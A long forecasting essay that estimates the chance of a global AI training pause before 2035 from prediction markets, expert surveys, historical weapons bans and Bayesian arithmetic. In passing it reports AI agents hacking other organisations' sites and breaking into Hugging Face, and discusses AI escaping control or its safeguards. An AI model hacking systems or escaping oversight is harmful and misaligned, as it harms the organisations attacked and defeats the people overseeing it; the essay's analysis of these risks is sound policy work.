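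The formula from the first section shows how odd this is. Suppose that one in five such treaties would include an enforced halt (an invented figure). With a 25% chance of a treaty, treaties would contribute 5 percentage points to the chance of a moratorium. The other 18 points would have to come from the 75% of cases without a treaty, which requires a 24% chance of a moratorium in those cases. Using the 40% chance of signature instead raises that figure to 25%.

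A moratorium could meet Manifold's terms without a treaty between Washington and Beijing. A coalition could try to impose one on China, or governments could pass matching national laws. But it is hard to believe that these routes would succeed a quarter of the time if the two governments could not even agree on a monitoring treaty.

More likely, different people answered the two questions, about seven months apart, and at least one group was wrong. The moratorium price is more doubtful because with only nine traders, one enthusiast can move it a long way. People who seek out such a question may also well want the answer to be yes, and one commenter wrote only "I hope so..."

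The Metaculus figures are not very reliable either. The chance of signature by 2035 was 59% in January 2025, when 19 people had forecast, and 40% later that year, when 26 had. The chance of membership was steadier. It was 30% in both October 2024 and July 2025, then fell to 25%. No event in 2025 clearly justified a fall of 19 points in the chance of signature and only five in the chance of membership, so much of the movement may just reflect a change in who was forecasting.

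### What the expert panel expects

The 2026 survey is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of the same kinds of people. It ran from 19 May to 10 June and included AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. For many questions, participants gave one answer assuming slow AI progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The published figures are medians.

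The experts and the superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic holding back its Mythos model and to European legal powers due to take effect in August. The others argued that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

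Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not meet the survey's criteria because Anthropic had already released both models, but it came close enough to make the forecast of 50% by 2030 look rather low.

A restriction on release is much weaker than a pause, because one government can impose it alone and the company can go on training. But the forecast does show that experts expect Western governments to override AI companies on safety grounds at some point, which any pause the companies did not want would require.

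LEAP's forecasts of an AI disaster may be more useful, since many people expect a pause only after one. The survey defined a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Assuming such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

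Multiplying these figures gives the chance of a major harm event by a given year:

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The first two columns are approximate because the product of two medians isn't exactly the median of the products. The experts' 31% corresponds to about 4% a year.

Participants most often imagined a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Some of these would frighten governments much more than others. A plane crash caused by faulty AI software could kill 50 people and lead only to new rules for aircraft.

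Jeremie Harris expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after a far larger disaster. The example in Shapira's interview is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. LEAP had no question about a disaster of that size. Its next threshold above 50 deaths was AI causing the death of more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave that a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The chance of a disaster large enough to change policy but small enough to leave governments working must lie between those figures and the ones for 50 deaths, which is a very wide range.

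### Company pauses as a test

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 yet, but several questions about company pauses have already resolved. A company pause is much easier to achieve than a global one, so these questions test forecasters' general judgment about AI and safety more than their judgment about treaties.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether one of the three would stop all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. On 14 November 2025 the 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. Manifold's copy of the question had been at 4% in February. None of the companies is known to have announced such a pause in time, so the answer should be NO. This is only weak evidence of the forecasters' accuracy, because just seven weeks remained by mid-November.

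Traders did worse on Kalshi's contract about company pauses, which runs until the end of 2026. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026 (ClearMarket, *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*) and 13% five days later (Solflare, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*). About ten weeks after that, OpenAI stopped some of its training. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and that both largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

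The contract should pay out if it is read literally. But the Center for American Progress also writes that neither company instituted a formal pause. A trader could also argue that the worries cited in CNET's August headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of New AI Models, Citing Cybersecurity Worries* (2026), are about security rather than safety. If Kalshi cannot determine the outcome from its sources, its terms let it decide the payment under its own rulebook.

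By October traders had reversed their view. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St. showed a Polymarket price implying a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month. OpenAI, its main rival, had ended its second halt nine days earlier, which made a pause at Anthropic seem more plausible.

Anthropic does not appear to have paused in October, so the contract probably resolved NO. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January 2027. Amodei said the company needed the six weeks to improve its safety and control systems. Anthropic moved more than 100 specialists to security work and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. InfoCity calls the delay a pause in its headline, although starting a run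 late isn't quite the same as stopping one.

The outcome doesn't show that the 40% forecast was wrong, since events with a 40% chance fail to happen more often than not, and this one nearly happened a few weeks late. The three cases do show how quickly opinion moved. Within a year, a company pause went from a remote possibility to close to an even bet, and little in the June price suggested this shift. Most of the long-range forecasts in the table predate it.

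### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts from the 2023 AI Pathways workshop. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and specialists for two days. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warns that the numbers have "low to moderate resilience".

The participants were pessimistic about government action. They gave a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be required by 2026. President Biden ordered American developers to report such runs in October 2023, five months after the results came out, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025, which it did not do. They were also too cautious about technical progress, giving a 45% chance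 that the open-source community would match GPT-4 by 2027, which it did in 2024.

One workshop group wrote a story about how a lasting pause might come about. In 2026, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal turns governments against the technology. The United States leads a push for a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first but joins because its access to chips depends on doing so. The group assumed that China would be at least five years behind, but the gap is now a matter of months, so the offer of chips would probably influence China less than it does in the story.

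The workshop also produced a rare estimate of how a disaster would change the chance of limits on AI. Participants put the chance of American limits on training by 2025 at 10%, rising to 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. They defined such a catastrophe very loosely, as any disaster that led a head of state, a foreign minister or another senior official from one of the five permanent members of the Security Council to express concern in public. They thought this 80% likely by 2030. A worse disaster might well more than triple the chance of limits, and the estimate is a guess about one country by a handful of people.

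Better evidence on accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions in 2022. According to results published in 2025, both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Participants' accuracy on such short-term questions was barely related to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run, so we can't use these results to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

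Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one in that time. Some specialists regard these underestimates as a single large error. They argue that all measures of AI progress rise together, so anyone who was wrong about one was wrong about them all, and that the next few years may be less surprising. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI.

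That second view is a problem for any forecast built on past bans. But the known errors are mostly about how fast the technology would improve, not what governments would agree to. Faster progress could make a pause more likely by causing more frightening incidents, or less likely because each country would have to give up more. So a forecaster who expects to be surprised by AI has no obvious reason to raise or lower their estimate of a pause's likelihood.

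The policy misses are more informative, though only two are clear. Forecasters gave low odds to Biden's reporting rule and to a company pause in 2026, and both happened. In each case, one president or one company could act alone. Forecasters have no comparable record on AI agreements between rival powers, because there have been almost none to predict.

AI systems may eventually make better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, though, they were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a pause would be if a disaster happened. The experts it consulted still ranked them below superforecasters on such questions.

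### Why prices on distant events go wrong

Even well-informed traders have little reason to correct a price on an event eight years away. Suppose that Manifold's question were on a real-money exchange and that a trader was certain no moratorium would happen. A contract that pays $1 if the answer is NO would cost 77 cents. The trader would collect the dollar after about 7.8 years, which is a return of:

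(1 / 0.77)^(1/7.8) − 1 ≈ 3.4% a year

At a price of 23%, a contract that pays $1 if there is no moratorium costs 77 cents. A trader certain of that outcome would earn about 3% a year by holding the contract until 2034, and a government bond might pay as much without the risk. A trader who thought the chance of a moratorium was 10% would expect only about 2% a year. But someone who thought it was 40% could buy a YES contract for 23 cents and expect to earn about 7% a year. Optimists about a moratorium therefore have more reason to bet than sceptics do, and the price can stay at 23% even if the true chance is far lower. Manifold's play money earns no interest elsewhere, but a bettor who ties it up until 2034 can't use it on questions that resolve next month.

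The risk of catastrophe also distorts prices, because traders care only about outcomes in which they survive to collect. With a 10% chance of a moratorium and a 5% chance of a fatal catastrophe without one, a selfish trader would value the YES contract at 10/95, or 10.5 cents. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the contract would be worth 12.5 cents. For anyone who isn't extremely worried about AI, this distortion is much smaller than the effect of locking money up.

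Low volume is a bigger problem than either of these. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in Kalshi's pause contract over the previous 24 hours. Estimates of the total ever traded in the contract range from ClearMarket's $5,000 to about $27,000 in an earlier Longterm Wiki summary. Kalshi handled roughly $142 billion across all its markets in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

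Most of that money is bet on other topics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Questions about AI diplomacy attract very few traders. In May, Struct listed a market on whether the Trump administration would announce an AI safety channel with China by May 22. Seven people had traded a total of $72 on it. The two governments agreed to set up such a channel in September.

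Vague rules also make forecasts hard to interpret. One Manifold question is whether the AI safety community will achieve "a significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. A yes requires two of three things: an agreement among at least three of the top five AI-producing countries, voluntary slowdowns at three of the top five companies, or "substantial regulatory barriers" in three of those countries. The slowdown must also be explicitly connected to safety and represent a "material change" of pace. Two people who expect the same events could give very different answers, depending on how they read "substantial" and "material."

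Kalshi's contract is simpler, but companies often delay a model to make it safer without calling the delay a pause. The Longterm Wiki points out that the contract in effect depends on whether The New York Times publishes a particular kind of article.

Metaculus avoids some of these faults because its forecasters stake only their reputation and lose nothing by waiting. On Manifold's moratorium question, the incentives and the likely sympathies of the few traders both push the price up. The 23% is therefore probably too high even for the event the question describes. It deserves less weight than the Metaculus treaty forecasts, though those come from only about two dozen people.

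## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Past bans suggest that a serious attempt by governments at a global AI pause before 2035 would have about a 10% chance of succeeding. An estimate for AI also has to account for how likely such an attempt is, how AI differs from earlier technologies, and whether something else might happen first. The three methods below combine these in different ways. They share some inputs, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation. Many of the inputs are judgements, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

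### Updating the historical record

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a pause is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no pause is coming. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the United States and China would open an incident channel in 60% of the futures that lead to a pause and in 40% of those that don't. The ratio is 1.5, so news of a channel would raise a 20% estimate to 27%.

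The old odds for AI depend on whether governments hold formal talks about a halt before 2035. A 70% chance seems reasonable, given the open letters, the bills in Congress and the company leaders' calls for a slower pace, but this is a judgement. Multiplying the 10% starting point by 70% gives 7%, or odds of 0.075. Four differences between AI and earlier technologies then change these odds.

**Verification.** *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, makes the most detailed case that the two governments could check each other. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to a slowdown called Plan A. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. The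 AI Futures Project also thinks a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning the race, so cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America even if the secret project failed. Limits on research remain very hard to check. Verification gets a ratio of 0.8, which represents a modest obstacle.

The 10% already comes from valuable, fast-moving technologies, so lowering the odds because AI is valuable would count the same fact twice. AI differs from those technologies in the danger it poses to its owner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's own AI systems could well turn against it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on it. A president might also be able to use superintelligent AI to become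 a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. These dangers give leaders a selfish reason to stop that they never had with the bomb, which justifies a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio would be much higher if most leaders believed the argument.

**Rivalry.** Past bans also involved rivals, so this ratio reflects only how today's rivalry differs from the Cold War. China is behind in AI, and American chip controls give it reason to see a pause as a trap. Kokotajlo offers a hopeful comparison with the Second World War, when Washington and Moscow coordinated constantly even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American bomb project. But the two countries were already fighting a common enemy. A ratio of 0.7 seems fair.

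**Current politics.** Trump's speech in Shenzhen is evidence against a pause, and Xi's calls for human control are weak evidence for one. But Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is fear of losing to China, which the ratio for rivalry already covers. The letters and bills already count towards the 70% chance of an attempt. The remaining evidence gets a ratio of about 0.9, which is close to 1 because Trump's term covers only about a quarter of the window.

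The new odds are 0.075 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.057, a probability of 5.4%. The adjustments nearly cancel out. A forecaster who ignored the overlaps and applied two further ratios of 0.5, one for AI's commercial value and one for Trump's opposition, would get 1.4% from the same facts.

### A tree with and without a disaster

To test how much an AI disaster would matter, a forecaster can split the future in two:

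P(pause) = P(disaster) × P(pause, given a disaster) + P(no disaster) × P(pause, given no disaster)

Expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute imply about a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035. It is harder to estimate how much more likely a pause would be after such an event. In the case tables, attempts that followed a shock succeeded about 1.1 times as often as the others. Forecasters at the 2023 workshop thought a moderate catastrophe would triple the chance of US limits on AI training.

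A smaller incident has already changed one well-informed forecast. In August 2026, the host of a Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and had cut the chance of an all-out race from 30% to 20%. The first change is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, which is a small update, though nobody died in the incident.

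An alarmed American government might also choose something other than a deal. *AI 2040* describes a path in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and another in which American companies slow down by only a few months, to keep their lead. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Washington might take over the companies. None of these would be a global AI pause. A disaster in 2034 would also leave hardly any time for a halt to start before 2035.

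For the middle case, suppose that a disaster doubles the chance of a pause. Without a disaster, there is a 50% chance of a serious attempt, which gives a 5% chance of a pause. After a disaster, an attempt is certain, which gives a 10% chance. With a 31% chance of a disaster, the total is 0.31 × 10% + 0.69 × 5%, or about 6.6%.

The total depends little on the chance of a disaster. Doubling that chance to 62% would raise the total only to 8.1%. The disaster forecasts matter a lot only to someone who thinks a pause is nearly impossible without a disaster (say, 1%) and quite likely after one (say, 30%), which would give a total of 10%.

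### A chain of steps

A third method multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for a pause. In the middle case, the chance that both governments want a pause is judged to be 25%. If they do, the chance that they agree on terms is 50%, and if they agree, the chance that the measure starts in time and lasts six months is 70%. The product is 8.8%.

The estimate for the last step, a signed treaty taking effect, is 70%, lower than the record of past weapons treaties might suggest. Nine of the ten signed treaties in the case tables took effect, but several did so without the leading powers, and the exception, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, is the one that required all of them to ratify. The 2035 deadline also makes the step harder.

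Chains like this can produce estimates that are far too low if a forecaster treats the steps as independent. For example, if each of ten governments has a 20% chance of wanting a pause, multiplying those chances puts the probability that all ten want one at about 1 in 10 million. But governments see the same accidents and hear the same warnings, so whatever persuades one is likely to persuade others.

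The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes how this mistake helped to imprison Sally Clark, an innocent British mother who had lost two babies. Unexplained infant deaths occurred in about one in 8,500 families like hers. A paediatrician multiplied that figure by itself and told the court that the chance of two such deaths was about one in 73 million. That would be right only if a first death did not change the risk of a second, but siblings share genes and a home. The court convicted Clark in 1999, and the conviction was overturned in 2003.

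A simple model shows the size of the error for two governments. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes visibly frightening. If it does, each government has an 80% chance of wanting a pause, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each government's overall chance is then:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

Multiplying 24% by itself gives 5.8%. The true chance that both want a pause is:

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 13.6%

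That is more than twice as high, and each further step that depends on the same alarm widens the gap.

Using conditional probabilities fixes this in principle, but people find them hard to estimate. To judge whether two governments could agree on terms, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which both already want to stop. Those governments would probably be frightened enough to accept inspections that seem unthinkable today. Most people picture today's leaders instead, so their estimates are too low. The chain can also leave out whole routes to a pause. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes one such route, regulation so strict that it works like a ban. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, although building a reactor is still legal. If both countries regulated frontier AI that strictly, the result could be a global pause without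 a negotiated agreement.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can be valid, although some people conclude that it is a fallacy, because a pause requires every step on whichever route it takes. Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in Soviet–American relations than another group gave to a break for any reason.

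The 90-page *AI 2040* has plenty of such detail. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Hobbhahn then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still good. Mowshowitz adds that any scenario, including what really happens, will contain unlikely events. Both are fair defences of the plan, but neither makes this sequence more probable. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

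Listing many routes to a pause can push an estimate too high, just as listing many steps can push it too low. People rarely give a plausible story a probability below 2% or 3%, so a forecaster who lists ten separate routes and gives each 3% would end up near 30%, mostly because the list is long. Using only three steps and one main route limits both errors.

### What might happen first

Superintelligent AI might arrive before any pause and make one impossible, either because the AI has escaped control or because whoever controls it no longer needs to negotiate. Progress might also stall, so that few people see a reason to pause. Past bans had no close equivalent to the first possibility, so the historical record doesn't account for it.

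Let λp be the yearly rate at which a pause would start, and λc the yearly rate of competing events that rule one out. If both rates are constant:

1. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(λp + λc)t).
2. The chance that a pause starts in a very short period *dt* after that is λp × dt × exp(−(λp + λc)t).
3. Adding up all these short periods from now until the deadline *T* gives the total:

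P = λp/(λp + λc) × (1 − exp(−(λp + λc)T))

The fraction at the front is the chance that a pause comes first, given that one of the two happens. The rest is the chance that either happens before the deadline.

Suppose the rate is 3% a year for a pause and 10% a year for a competing event. Over 8.07 years, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happens, and a 23.1% chance that the first to happen is the pause. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of a pause, compared with 21.5% if no competing event were possible. A 10% rate implies a 55% chance of a competing event by 2035 if no pause comes first, which is a high but not extreme estimate among people who work on AI safety.

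Some people expect superintelligence much sooner. Paul Christiano gives it a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). If that chance stayed the same every year, it would equal a continuous hazard rate of about 40% a year, and the 15% estimate for a pause would fall to 6.7%. But a superintelligence that its developers still controlled would not rule out a pause, and it might frighten both governments into agreeing to one.

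Faster progress could therefore raise both rates. If both doubled, to 6% and 20%, the chance of a pause would rise from 15% to 20%. Forecasters who shorten their AI timelines should lower the estimate only if they expect governments to react too slowly.

### Sceptical, middle and favourable inputs

The table gives all the inputs. The values in the middle column are judgements, except for the 10% success rate, which comes from the case tables, and the 31% chance of a disaster. The last column gives an argument or a source for the outer values, but in most rows the exact numbers are still judgements.

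| Input | Sceptical | Middle | Favourable | Sceptical and favourable arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Historical record* | | | | |
| A serious attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | 16% | The missile defence treaty counts as a failure; biological weapons count as valuable |
| A serious attempt happens | 50% | 70% | 90% | Trump rejects limits; Congress and voters want them |
| Verification (ratio) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Sacks says nobody can verify compliance; AI Futures Project says inspectors can |
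| Stakes (ratio) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Leaders doubt that superintelligence is near; Kokotajlo's argument about danger to the owner persuades them |
| Rivalry (ratio) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | Global Times sees a plan to hold China back; wartime allies cooperated without trust |
| Politics (ratio) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | Trump's Shenzhen speech; his term ends in 2029 |
| *Disaster tree* | | | | |
| Disaster before 2035 | 18% | 31% | 35% | The public's forecast with the experts' timing; the superforecasters' forecast |
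| Pause without a disaster | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | Half the historical success rate, and an even chance of an attempt; the full rate, and a certain attempt |
| Effect of a disaster | × 1.1 | × 2 | × 3 | The case tables; the 2023 workshop |
| *Chain of steps* | | | | |
| Both governments want a pause | 10% | 25% | 50% | Critics of Plan A say neither country would ever do it; AI dominates the 2028 election, as in *AI 2040* |
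| They agree on terms | 30% | 50% | 60% | Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much; a high cap would need few inspections |
| It starts in time and lasts | 50% | 70% | 90% | The comprehensive test ban; the nine treaties that took effect |
| *All three methods* | | | | |
| Yearly rate of competing events | 17% | 10% | 5% | An even chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, the default date in *AI 2040*; slower progress |

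To allow for competing events, the calculation converts each result into a yearly rate over 8.07 years and puts it into the formula above. The results are:

| Method | Sceptical | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record, before competing events | 0.5% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Historical record, after | 0.3% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Disaster tree, before | 2.5% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Disaster tree, after | 1.4% | 4.5% | 14% |
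| Chain of steps, before | 1.5% | 8.8% | 27% |
| Chain of steps, after | 0.8% | 6.0% | 22% |

Adjusted for competing events, the middle results average about 5%. The outer columns slightly overstate the uncertainty, because few people would take the sceptical or the favourable side on every question.

The estimate depends most on whether both governments will want a pause. Raising that input from 10% to 50%, with the other steps in the chain at their middle values, raises the result from 3.5% to 17.5% before accounting for competing events. In the disaster tree, the chance of a pause without a disaster has the largest effect, changing the result from 3.3% to 13%. Varying the verification ratio across its whole range changes the historical estimate only from 3.4% to 7.9%. Better inspection technology would make a pause more likely, but a forecaster will learn more by tracking whether the two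 leaders want one.

Published ranges for similar events extend well above 5%. *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five *AI 2040* authors gave estimates of 3% to 15% for Plan A and 25% to 50% for an all-out race. Neither Plan A range has a 2035 deadline. Plan A would count as a global AI pause in its first year, when both countries stop all new training and install devices to check on each other, even if the plan later failed. An indefinite shutdown that bound both countries would also count, but *AI 2040* lists it separately. The same forecasters should therefore give a global pause a somewhat higher chance than Plan A.

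These authors' estimates deserve some weight, though less than the historical record. They have thought about such a deal more than almost anyone, but they want it to happen and spent most of a year writing a vivid story about one. Forecasters also underestimated the chance of restraint in the two clear cases where a government or a company restrained AI, which is a small reason to go above 5%.

The final estimate is about **7%**, with a reasonable range from **2% to 20%**. The increase from 5% to 7% and the ends of the range are judgements. Someone who puts the chance at 2% would mostly believe that neither government will want to stop, or that superintelligence will arrive before they want to. An estimate of 20% would require believing that AI will soon frighten both governments and that they could then quickly issue matching orders.

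### Events to watch

If governments opened formal talks on training limits, that would justify one of the largest increases in the estimate. Based on the historical record, a serious attempt that began now would have a 19% chance of success, and raising the estimate from 7% to 19% requires a likelihood ratio of about 3. The next opportunity to open such talks is the G20 summit in December.

American law is the next thing to watch. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted writing a scenario in which little happens before a deal with China. He now thinks a deal is more likely if the United States first adopts a good version of the rules at home. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, aimed at models that escape their safeguards. Bipartisan sponsorship matters while Trump can veto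 bills, but a power to shut down one rogue model is much narrower than a power to stop training.

The ratios in the table are rough judgements, and each applies to a starting estimate of 7%. Multiplying two of them together double-counts evidence when one event causes the other. If a disaster leads to talks, for example, the ratio for the talks already includes most of the disaster's effect.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | 7% becomes |
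|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing open formal talks on limiting training | 3 | 18% |
| AI that has escaped control kills thousands of people | 4 | 23% |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 1.5 | 10% |
| Another serious escape or hack by AI agents, with no deaths | 1.2 | 8% |
| The United States offers to ease chip controls in return for limits on training | 2 | 13% |
| Congress gives the government power to stop training runs | 1.5 | 10% |
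| The incident channel starts working | 1.1 | 8% |
| The two leaders issue another general statement about human control | 1 | 7% |
| The next American president campaigns on a deal with China to slow AI | 2.5 | 16% |
| The next American president campaigns on winning the AI race | 0.5 | 4% |
| AI fully automates AI research before any talks begin | 0.5 | 4% |
| War or a blockade over Taiwan | 0.3 | 2% |

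The estimate should also fall as time passes without a pause. If there is no relevant news, a constant yearly rate would lower it to about 5% by January 2029 and 3.5% by January 2031. If formal talks still haven't begun by 2031, the estimate should be closer to 2%, because any deal would then have to move faster than almost every treaty in the record.
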